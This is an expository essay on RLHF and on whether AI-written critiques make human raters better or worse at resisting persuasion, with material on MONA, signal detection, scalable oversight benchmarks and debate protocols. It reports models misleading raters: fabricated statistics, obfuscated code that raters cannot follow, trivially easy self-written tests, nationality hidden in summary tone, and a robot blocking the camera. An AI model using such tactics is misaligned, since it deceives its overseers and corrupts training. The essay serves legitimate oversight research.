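# Whether AI critiques make human raters harder or easier to persuade

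## How human approval trains a model and where persuasion enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. Raters judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they approve of more likely. Because training rewards approval, it also rewards bad answers that raters mistake for good ones. One proposed remedy is to give raters a critic, a second AI model that describes the flaws in each answer.

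Suppose a rater has ten minutes to decide whether a program solves a programming problem. The program comes with a confident explanation and passes the three small tests she has time to write. But it fails whenever a number appears twice in the input, and none of her tests includes a repeated number. Without help, she approves the program. Then she reads a critique in which another AI claims that the program mishandles repeated numbers. She enters a list with a repeated number, sees the program fail, and changes her verdict.

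The same arrangement could have gone badly. If the critique had complained just as confidently about a correct line, she might have spent her last minutes checking it, found nothing wrong, and approved the faulty program with more confidence than before. If the program had been correct, she might have rejected it over a complaint she had no time to check. So it is an open question whether critiques make it harder for a model to win approval for a wrong answer, or just give raters a second persuasive text when they already have trouble judging the first.

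The time limit is realistic. Raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had ten minutes for each program and three minutes for each question about a long passage.

### From a rater's verdict to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for RLHF on language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. The researchers trained a model on these answers to get a starting policy ("policy" means the model being trained).

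1. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater ranks them from best to worst.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and its training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one.
4. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

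The contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The last stage used about 31,000 more prompts, with the reward model scoring the answers in place of human raters. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new rankings of the improved policy's answers.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the goal of the last stage as a formula. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer, the policy $\pi$ should maximize

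$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

The first term is the average score from the reward model. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy's answers drift from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets its weight. Neither term directly measures whether $y$ is correct. Correctness affects the result only to the extent that the raters noticed it and the reward model learned to reflect what they noticed.

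Raters do notice a good deal. On tasks where answers should contain only information from the source text, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of the trained model's answers, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3. Training on approval made the model more accurate on these tasks, as one would hope when raters can compare an answer with its source.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time judges it correct, and what score the training process gives it. Training raises the score. Raters' approval tends to rise too, since the score is modeled on their judgments, but correctness may stay the same. In their programming task, raters' verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49, while one rater's verdicts correlated with another's at 0.63. The raters agreed with each other more than with the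 facts, so a policy that learns what their verdicts have in common will also learn some of the mistakes they share.

In one example from that experiment, the policy before RLHF wrote an incorrect program with a clearly separated checking function, where raters could find the error. After RLHF, it solved the same problem with tangled nested loops that raters could not follow, so they wrote tests instead, all of which passed. Yet this program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the readable one. Across the experiment, RLHF raised false acceptance, the rate at which raters approve wrong answers.

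Other systems trained on human approval misled their evaluators before language models did. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. It instead put its hand between the object and the camera, and the human evaluator rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the object.

RLHF is now only one part of model training. Lambert places it alongside other methods, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks like mathematics where a program can check the result. Human approval remains important for work that no program can check, and raters' mistakes are hardest to discover there because no program can check the work.

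### Steering the rater later and persuading her now

A policy can exploit a fallible rater over several steps or within one. A step here is a stretch of output that ends when the policy receives a reward or a response it can react to, so a single answer of any length is one step.

Manipulation across steps means acting now to make the rater easier to please later. A model might get the rater to agree early in a conversation that only two test cases matter, then several turns later submit a program that handles only those two. Persuasion within a step needs no preparation, because the answer itself makes a wrong conclusion look right and earns the reward immediately.

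Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages both. At step $i$, in situation $s_i$, it favours the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The sum is what makes preparation pay, since it credits the present action with everything the action makes possible afterwards.

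Single-step training, also called myopic training, deletes the sum. On its own that would produce a policy with no reason to lay groundwork of any kind, honest groundwork included. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", put the foresight back by another route. Their policy maximizes

$$r_{\mathrm{MONA}}(s_i,a_i) = r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

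at each step and nothing beyond it. The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward for the action. The second, $r^A$, is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A human rater can fill that role. The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing what the action actually led to.

Suppose that making the rater more receptive lowers the model's reward by 0.1 in this step and raises it by 0.5 in the next. Under ordinary reinforcement learning with $\gamma = 1$, this is a net gain of 0.4, so the behavior is reinforced. Under MONA it is a loss of 0.1, unless the overseer happens to approve of it. If a misleading sentence instead raises the rater's approval of the current answer by 0.2, it is a gain of 0.2 under both rules.

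Farquhar and colleagues tested the rule on a two-step coding task. A language model first wrote test cases, and was rewarded if they were valid and correct but not for making them thorough. It then wrote a program and was rewarded if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivially easy tests and poor programs that passed them. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards earned less reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. This is good evidence that the rule removes the incentive it targets. It is little evidence about human raters, because automatic scoring and a language model took their place. An independent follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), replaces ideal approval with learned approval in a small gridworld and also has no human raters.

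The ban on observed outcomes matters because approval that depends on outcomes brings later rewards back into training. In another task, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers meant it to ignore the applicant's nationality, but had arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. When the researchers then calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result, the model learned to do this again, even though it was still trained to optimize only one step ahead.

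MONA does not prevent persuasion within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their rule, a policy choosing an action has no incentive to control later situations or rewards, but still has one to control its current reward and the current approval. They note that the policy therefore gains by making a human rater think that the action will turn out well. Their example of a failure that MONA cannot fix is sycophancy, where a model tells users what they already believe. They also allow the policy to explain its action before the overseer judges it, and they warn that such explanations can make this kind of exploitation more likely. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that training still rewards the agent for whatever makes its plan look best when it is judged.

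Standard RLHF is in much the same position even without MONA. Lambert explains that it usually treats one prompt and one answer as a complete episode, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. The policy usually has no later step to prepare for, so in this setting it can only learn to exploit raters within a single answer.

The MONA researchers, Farquhar and colleagues, accept this trade-off. They argue that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and usually do less damage, and they advise developers to limit each step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. That advice is sound when the work divides into small pieces. A proof or a legal analysis may not, and then the rater again faces an answer she doesn't have time to check. To address exploitation within a step, the researchers look to other methods, in particular those that improve the overseer's ability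 to tell good behaviour from bad, a category that includes the AI critic.

### The critic beside the rater

In the basic set-up, the critic receives the prompt and the policy's answer and writes one or more critiques. The rater reads the answer and the critiques, then gives her verdict. If developers use that verdict for training, they train the reward model on it just as they would on an unassisted one. The critic can therefore affect the policy only by changing the rater's verdict.

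An early version of this comes from OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). Raters who saw eight critiques of each summary found more flaws than a control group that had no help. The researchers built the critic because models may learn to produce outputs that look good but contain errors raters systematically miss. The hope is that critiques will prompt raters to check for things they would never have thought of, such as repeated numbers. If critics do this reliably, wrong answers earn less reward, however well they read, and training favors correct answers more strongly.

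The opposing expectation starts from the rater's limits, which the critic does not remove. She needs help because she cannot evaluate the answer properly in the time she has, but the critique is another AI-written text, often on the same difficult subject, and she may be no better able to evaluate it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which an overseer bases approval on the forecasts of a more powerful predictor. The overseer gets better forecasts but now has to worry about whether the predictor is reporting what matters. In the loan task, a forecaster might detect the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention that the model was cheating.

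Readers of the MONA blog post raised the same point. One asked whether this kind of training would simply teach the policy to produce actions that look good to whoever judges them. Another proposed giving the human rater AI debaters that point out problems with each step, and noted that this assumes the rater and her AI helpers together are not so easy to fool that their feedback becomes useless. The commenter thought this assumption was safe for systems below superhuman ability, but that is a guess about how people behave when an AI advises them, and only experiments with people can settle it.

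### Persuasion that depends on the truth and persuasion that does not

In the opening case, the critique persuaded the rater legitimately. It named an input, and the program failed when she tried it. If the claim had been false, the program would have run correctly and the critique would no longer have persuaded her. Persuasion by sound reasons succeeds because the claim is true, and a rater who checks a false claim will discover that it is false.

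The other sort of persuasion works whether or not the claim is true. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a policy trained with RLHF used fabricated statistics to defend a wrong answer about the funding of open-access journals. A rater agreed, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Such statistics can be invented for either answer. The policy also learned to write coherent arguments that contained a subtle error about cause and effect, whereas the model before RLHF had made cruder errors that raters often caught. Only this second sort of persuasion is a concern here, and it is as much a concern in critiques as in answers.

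In a single case, it is hard to tell whether a rater was persuaded by a good argument or by an expert tone. She may accept a true critique merely because it sounds expert. Her verdict is then correct, but a false critique in the same tone would have persuaded her just as much. Training uses her verdict without her reasons, so it will reinforce an expert tone as readily as a good argument if both win approval. To distinguish the two, a researcher has to compare how raters respond to true and false claims. This requires gold labels, which are verdicts on the answers that are trusted as correct and hidden from the raters.

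## What it means for a rater to become harder to persuade

With gold labels, a researcher can count both false acceptances and false rejections, in which a rater rejects or marks down a sound answer. Counting only false acceptances is misleading. Suppose a critic complained so forcefully about every answer that raters rejected all of them. False acceptances would fall to zero, but the raters would be judging no better than before, and a model could no longer convince them of a correct answer.

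### Overselling and underselling

Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of an answer $y$, $r(y)$ the approval it gets from a rater working alone, and $r(y,c)$ the approval it gets after she reads a critique $c$. All three range from 0 to 1. If an answer can only be right or wrong, $q$ is 1 or 0, and $r$ is the chance that a rater approves it.

Among all the answers the policy can write, the room to oversell, $O$, is the largest excess of approval over quality. The room to undersell, $U$, is the largest shortfall:

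$$O = \max_y\,[\,r(y)-q(y)\,], \qquad U = \max_y\,[\,q(y)-r(y)\,].$$

With a critic present, $r(y,c)$ replaces $r(y)$ in both $O$ and $U$. The critic makes raters harder to persuade only if $O$ shrinks and $U$ does not grow. This notation is only meant to make the argument easier to follow and does not come from a published result.

The condition on $U$ matters because training compares answers with each other. Suppose the policy can write two programs for the same problem. Raters approve the correct but oddly written one 70% of the time and the broken but polished one 75% of the time, so training favors the broken one. A critic that finds fault with everything then lowers approval to 40% for the correct program and 50% for the broken one. The room to oversell has shrunk from 0.75 to 0.50, but training still favors the broken program because the room to undersell has grown from 0.30 to 0.60.

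A short derivation shows how the two quantities combine. Let $\hat{y}$ be the best answer the policy could write and $y^*$ the answer with the highest approval. Then

$$q(\hat{y}) - U \;\le\; r(\hat{y}) \;\le\; r(y^*) \;\le\; q(y^*) + O,$$

so choosing by approval costs at most $O + U$ in quality. A critic that lowers $O$ by some amount and raises $U$ by the same amount leaves this limit where it was.

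Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, define two similar quantities for a rater who sees only part of what a model did. Overestimation error is how far her estimate of the outcome exceeds its true value, and underestimation error is how far it falls short. They average each error over a policy's behavior, whereas $O$ and $U$ take the worst case. Under simplifying assumptions about the rater, they prove that if a policy looks best to her but isn't, then compared with the truly best policy it must lead her to overestimate its outcomes more, or sacrifice real value so that she underestimates them less, or both.

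In one set of examples, an assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log. If she is too quick to assume that a log without error messages means success, the assistant learns to hide error messages. If she is too suspicious of such a log, the assistant learns to add details she would rather not read, even though the installation would have succeeded without them. Excessive doubt therefore harms training too, because the assistant puts effort into making successful work look successful. The rater in these examples is a mathematical model, so the examples show that this incentive exists but not how strongly real people would create it.

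### Better judgment or more doubt

Suppose a rater working alone approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. One critic only makes her more doubtful in general, so she approves 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Another critic helps her tell right answers from wrong ones, so she still approves 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | $d'$ | Accuracy when half the answers are right | Accuracy when nine in ten are right |
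|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 65% | 85% |
| With the doubt-spreading critic | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 70% | 70% |
| With the discriminating critic | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | 80% | 88% |

Both critics halve false acceptance, so an experiment that showed raters only wrong answers would produce the same result for both. They differ in false rejection, which stays at 10% with the discriminating critic and triples to 30% with the other.

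The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") comes from signal detection theory, which researchers first used to study perception. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the idea with two overlapping bell curves. For a rater, one curve shows how sound right answers seem to her, and the other shows how sound wrong answers seem. Right answers tend to seem sounder, and she approves every answer above some cut-off. Better judgment moves the curves apart, which increases $d'$, while more doubt only raises the cut-off.

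The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers approved}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers approved}).$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 1.282 for 90%, 0.253 for 60% and 0 for 50%, so the rater alone has a $d'$ of 1.03. With the doubt-spreading critic, the shares are 70% and 30%, which have $z$ values of 0.524 and −0.524 and give a $d'$ of 1.05. The small rise comes from using round percentages, since with unchanged discrimination she would have approved about 31% of the wrong answers instead of 30%. The discriminating critic raises $d'$ to 1.81. The formula assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which may not hold for real raters, so researchers should also report the two approval rates.

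Raters' accuracy alone can hide this because it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. When half the answers are right, the doubt-spreading critic appears to help, raising accuracy from 65% to 70%. When 90% are right, the same critic lowers accuracy from 85% to 70%. It raises accuracy only if fewer than 60% of the answers are right. Experiments often use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but a capable model may be right most of the time, so a critic that raises accuracy in an experiment can lower it in practice.

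This problem has already come up in research on misinformation. In the online game *Bad News*, players practice spreading misinformation so that they will recognize it later. Early evaluations found that players trusted fake headlines less after the game. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a later reanalysis that measured general suspicion separately from the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. In all but two cases, only suspicion had increased.

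One of the two exceptions was an Indian study with 1,002 participants, who saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. The second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and her co-authors reversed the order of the sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants and found no significant change in discrimination or in general suspicion. They also point out that most people see more true news than false, so a general rise in suspicion (the last column of the table) would probably do more harm than good.

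Specific tips can improve discrimination, though. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, the median $d'$ was 0.40 for people who read specific tips and 0.25 for people who read none. It was 0.30 for people who read general tips, which was not reliably different from no tips. A critique that names a failing input is more like a specific tip than a general one, but these participants judged headlines without an AI critic advising them on each one.

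*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI systems. By the same reasoning, if raters give lower ratings after reading critiques, that alone does not show that they are judging better.

### Answers selected to persuade

These percentages are averages over ordinary answers, but training moves a policy towards whatever raters approve, including wrong answers whose flaws they tend to miss. Raters can be much less likely to reject those answers than ones with ordinary mistakes.

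The discriminating critic's 30% rate of false acceptance could be an average over two kinds of wrong answers. In the first kind, which makes up nine out of ten wrong answers, the critic names the real flaw and raters approve only 25%. In the second, it misses the flaw and complains about something harmless. Raters check the complaint, find nothing wrong, and approve 75%. If raters working alone approve 60% of both kinds, the critic halves the average rate of false acceptance but raises the room to oversell from 0.60 to 0.75.

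Even light selection exploits this weakness. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, each wrong answer has a 10% chance of being one the critic mishandles. Suppose developers use best-of-N selection, drawing 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted approval. The chance that the critic mishandles at least one of the 16 is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%. If the predictions are accurate, raters will approve about 66% of the wrong answers selected this way, compared with the 60% they approved without a critic.

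An experiment on persuasion therefore needs answers chosen to win approval from raters who have the critic's help, or written by a policy trained to win it. Answers that fooled unassisted raters are a weaker test, because the critic may critique those well and fail on others. No experiment can try every answer, so the worst case it finds is only a lower limit on how much an answer can be oversold to assisted raters.

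### The option of simply deferring

A rater could also approve every answer without judging it. If nine in ten answers are right, she will be correct 90% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table, including the 88% she reaches with the discriminating critic. She is more accurate with that critic than when approving everything only if fewer than 87.5% of the answers are right.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to a language model. They knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

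People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after the conversation. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better to accept its answer every time. They showed some judgment, moving less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, but not enough to make up for the times they resisted it when it was right. A study of critiques also needs to compare raters' accuracy with the model's, because a rise in accuracy may only mean that raters have become more willing to go along with a model that is usually right.

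Blind approval is useless for training, however accurate it is, because every answer gets full approval. The policy gains nothing by being right and has as much room as possible to oversell. A rater can defer just as blindly to the critic, rejecting an answer whenever the critic objects and approving it otherwise. She then resists persuasion only as well as the critic does, and she approves any flawed answer the critic doesn't object to.

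### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures this incentive directly. Scalable oversight means supervising AI models on work that their supervisors cannot easily judge. Most earlier experiments measured how often a judge, the person or model that decides between answers, chose the right one. The paper instead measures how much better an adviser does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one.

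They run each question twice with the same judge. In one run the adviser argues for the true answer, and $p_T$ is the probability the judge then gives to that answer. In the other run the adviser argues for the false answer, and $p_F$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer. The agent score difference is

$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F.$$

The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. In this example, the judge believes a lying adviser more often than not, but still believes a truthful one more often.

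To show what judge accuracy misses, Sudhir and his co-authors describe a method in which the adviser chooses an answer and the judge always believes the adviser. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The trusting judge would therefore be highly accurate, but $p_T$ and $p_F$ are both 1, so the score difference is zero. Judge accuracy depends partly on how honest today's advisers are, while the score difference measures what they would gain by lying.

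Unlike $d'$, the score does not separate discrimination from doubt. If we use the approval rates in the worked example as the judge's probabilities, the rater alone scores 0.41, the doubt-spreading critic 0.85 and the discriminating critic 1.10. Spreading doubt roughly doubles the score with almost no gain in discrimination, because it widens the gap in approval between right and wrong answers from 30 points to 40. That improves the incentive, since this rater started out too lenient. But a rater who approved only 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones would score 2.30 with a $d'$ of just 1.04, so false rejections still need to be counted separately.

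For their experiment, Sudhir and his co-authors used a second version of the score, which is based on squared errors instead of logarithms and runs from −2 to 2. Extreme doubt earns less under this version, so the rater who approves 10% and 1% would score only 0.18. The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as advisers.

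| What the judge had to go on | Score difference |
|---|---|
| Its own view, with no adviser | 1.24 |
| One argument from one adviser | 1.23 |
| One adviser whom it could question (consultancy) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Two advisers arguing for opposite answers (debate) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

When the judge read one argument, a setup the researchers use as a simplified model of RLHF, the adviser had no more reason to be truthful than if the judge had read nothing. The adviser had much less reason to be truthful when the judge questioned it. The researchers suspect that this made the judge easier to manipulate. Debate did best, but was only modestly better than relying on the judge's own view.

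These results are weak evidence about human raters. The judge was a small language model, the experiment included no critic, and the advisers lied because the researchers told them to, which may produce weaker lies than training for approval would. The scores are also averages over questions. Sudhir and his co-authors propose a worst-case version for future work, since a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge approves could cause serious harm.

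## Why checking a criticism should be easier than finding the flaw

In the opening case, the rater could not find the failing input on her own, but she needed only seconds to test it once the critique had named it. The argument for critics generalizes from cases like this one and has four premises:

1. Checking a stated flaw is easier than finding it.
2. The critic knows about the flaw.
3. The critic can put the flaw into words that the rater can follow.
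4. The rater can tell a true criticism from a false one.

### Finding a flaw and checking one

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) supports the first premise with a comparison from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much work they take to solve. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had already made this comparison. The rater is like a computer with limited time, and the AI model is like one with unlimited power. The question is which problems the weak computer can solve correctly with help from a strong one it doesn't trust.

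The simplest problems, the class P, are those the weak computer can solve alone. Raters who train a model by writing example answers can only handle these problems, because they must produce the answers themselves. The class NP adds problems whose solutions may be very hard to find but are easy to check. In 3-SAT, for example, a solver gets a long list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true" and must make each variable true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution may mean trying a huge number of combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the list. RLHF can also handle these problems, because raters only have to judge answers.

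Critiques correspond to the next level up, where an answer is good if no recognizable criticism of it exists. Write $V(x,y)=1$ if the rater can confirm that $y$ is a right answer to $x$, and $V(x,y,c)=1$ if she still accepts $y$ after checking critique $c$. The two levels are then

$$\exists y\; V(x,y)=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists y\,\forall c\; V(x,y,c)=1.$$

Writing a program that works on every input is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The rater cannot test every input, but one failing input is enough to reject the program, and the critic's job is to supply it. Critiques of critiques add a third level, and a debate with enough rounds reaches the much larger class PSPACE.

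The comparison shows what would follow if all four premises held. "For every $c$" means that the critic always finds a decisive criticism if one exists, and $V$ stands for a rater who never misjudges that criticism. Even the assumption that NP is larger than P is unproven, though most computer scientists believe it.

For some questions, a criticism is as hard to check as the answer itself. Saunders and colleagues give the example of asking a model how to solve climate change, which may raise complex economic questions that may themselves depend on climate predictions. Suppose a critic objects that a proposed carbon tax would cost more than it saves. The rater needs the same forecasts to judge this objection as she needed to judge the proposal. She knows where to look, but she is no better able to tell whether the critique is right.

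Their own data also give some reason for doubt. When two raters compared critiques of summaries for helpfulness, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared the summaries themselves. If critiques were much easier to judge, we would expect raters to agree on them more often. But the test is indirect, because two raters can agree that both critiques are true and still disagree about which matters more.

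Further exchanges can sometimes reduce a criticism that is hard to check to one that is easy to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI reviewer claims that a function in a large code change returns a wrong value. The AI that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check that claim quickly without understanding the rest of the code. The climate objection is harder because each reply may raise a question as broad as the last.

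### Recognizing a flaw and putting it into words

Saunders and colleagues argue that recognizing an error can be easier than avoiding it, just as checking a solution can be easier than finding one. This matters because a critic is often the same model as the policy, or a similar one. *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) raises the objection that a model aware of a flaw would not have produced it. That objection assumes a model writes the best answer it can, but a policy trained for approval may write a flawed answer even if the same model could recognize the flaw when asked.

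To study this, they trained models to write answers, to judge whether an answer had a flaw, and to write critiques. Each model learned all three tasks together, so the critic should know about any mistake that the answer-writer knows about. They then compared three measures:

- The **generator** measure, $G$, is the average quality of a single answer.
- The **discriminator** measure, $D$, is the average quality when the model writes $N$ answers and keeps the one it rates least likely to contain a flaw.
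- The **critique** measure, $C$, is the average quality when the model writes $N$ answers with a critique of each, a human checks the critiques, and the answer with the least severe valid criticism wins.

In the main results, $N$ was 2. All three measures are in units of answer quality, so they can be subtracted. $D-G$ measures how well the model recognizes its own poor answers, and $C-G$ measures how much its critiques help to screen them out. $D-C$ is the gap between recognizing flaws and describing them. A positive gap means the model can recognize bad answers that its critiques don't expose.

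The first two gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. This supports the second premise, at least for answers that nobody had optimized against the critic. The third gap depended on the task. For every task except summarization, a program with access to the right answers replaced the human.

| Task | What a critique had to do | $D-C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing what a passage says on a topic | Point out a flaw in the summary | Positive |
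| 3-SAT | Name a condition that the answer breaks | Positive |
| Adding two six-digit numbers | Name a wrong digit and give the right one | Negative |
| RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions | Name a wrong answer and give the right one | Negative |

On summarization, the most realistic task, the gap between recognizing a poor summary and explaining what is wrong with it stayed about the same as models grew. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also got better at recognizing poor summaries.

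A negative gap seems impossible at first, since it means that a model articulates flaws better than it recognizes them. The explanation is that $C$ includes outside help. Suppose a model has written one right sum and one wrong one and cannot tell which is which. Its own judgment picks the right sum 50% of the time. Now it guesses a faulty digit in each, and its guess about the wrong sum is correct 30% of the time. The checker throws out every false complaint, so the right sum wins whenever the guess about the wrong one is correct, and otherwise half the time:

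$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.50 = 0.65.$$

The model has gained 15 points by guessing and having the rater check whether it was right. Saunders and colleagues call this a genuine advantage of having a human in the loop and expect it to shrink as models improve. But the gain depends entirely on the rater. A rater who also accepted 30% of the false complaints about the correct sum would be back at 50%.

The positive gap on summarization also needs careful interpretation. Some of the discriminator's success may come from shortcuts, such as recognizing the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to have flaws without identifying what is wrong with this one. In that case, even a critique that included everything the model had detected about the summary would give the rater nothing useful. Better critiques narrowed the gap. The critique measure rose when people judged eight critiques of each answer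 instead of one, though it still seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

If the discriminator does better than the critic, developers could drop the critiques and train the policy on the discriminator's verdicts. But a discriminator learns from human labels, so if no programmer knows about a common security vulnerability, the labels will mark vulnerable code as safe. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, and a programmer might then confirm it. This is the best reason to want a model to describe flaws in words, and it applies to the hard tasks where developers most need critics.

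Selecting answers by their critiques also soon stopped producing better ones as the number of candidates grew. Keeping the best of four summaries was consistently better than keeping the best of two, but keeping the best of eight may have been worse than keeping the best of four, though the data were noisy. If the drop is real, choosing from more summaries was starting to favor ones whose flaws the critic missed, the weakness described in the best-of-16 example. The models had learned by imitating people, and the researchers don't know whether critics would keep up if models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the answers and the critiques.

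### Arguments with no flaw that anyone can find

A critic sometimes knows that an answer is wrong but can't point to the flaw. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in debates between people about physics questions. A debater defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

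Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but a dishonest debater says it is and offers two claims: it has no prime factor below some number $X$, and it has none above $X$. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. The opponent can therefore say only that there is a mistake somewhere. If the dishonest debater splits the claims into narrower ranges, the opponent still can't say where the mistake is.

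Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a real debate fail, because the honest side could explain that the proof behind the fast test is much easier to check. They found no similar reply for the honest side in the physics debates. There, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for it, assumes it, and repeats the process many times. By then the argument rests on several false but plausible claims, and the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

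An honest argument can look the same as a dishonest one. Suppose each side presents 100 steps, all of which must hold, and the dishonest argument contains one false step. A judge with time to check five steps will find it 5% of the time. She cannot simply reject long arguments, because the honest one is just as long. Even if she is 99% sure of each of its steps and treats them as independent, she should be only about 37% sure of its conclusion.

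An honest critic facing an obfuscated argument might be able to write only that the conclusion is wrong and that it cannot locate the error. The rater cannot check that claim, and a dishonest critic could write the same about a sound argument. The honest critic can still help if it has a separate disproof, such as an input on which the program fails. But Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often trust a conclusion because of intuitions built over many cases, which they cannot turn into steps a layperson could verify.

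One solution is to make the policy write out every step in a form that people can judge. The critic then names one step, and the rater checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes such a protocol and its main difficulty. An AI may solve a problem quickly with learned shortcuts, but the version that people can check may be far too long to write. If the AI instead states only the main steps and expands whichever one the critic disputes, it can again hide a mistake among steps that neither side can solve.

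### Replacing the critic's objection with probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, removes the need to locate the flaw.

1. The prover gives an answer and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks one subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
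4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gets a larger reward the further off the estimator's probabilities are, but only if the prover correctly named the direction of the error. The standard in the last round is the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it is whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous probability.

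Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can report that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If people could judge the subclaims directly, a prover who picked one and bet that 90% was too low would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time. That bet and the opposite one both average zero, so the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw from itself as well as from its opponent.

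An honest prover must still be able to win, which requires two assumptions. It has to know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up, and its argument has to be stable. An argument is stable with constant $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being changed,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Overturning that result requires discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies (one-sixth of all the studies), so $\rho$ is 4. If an argument instead has 100 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong, $\rho$ is 100. Small doubts about the steps can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

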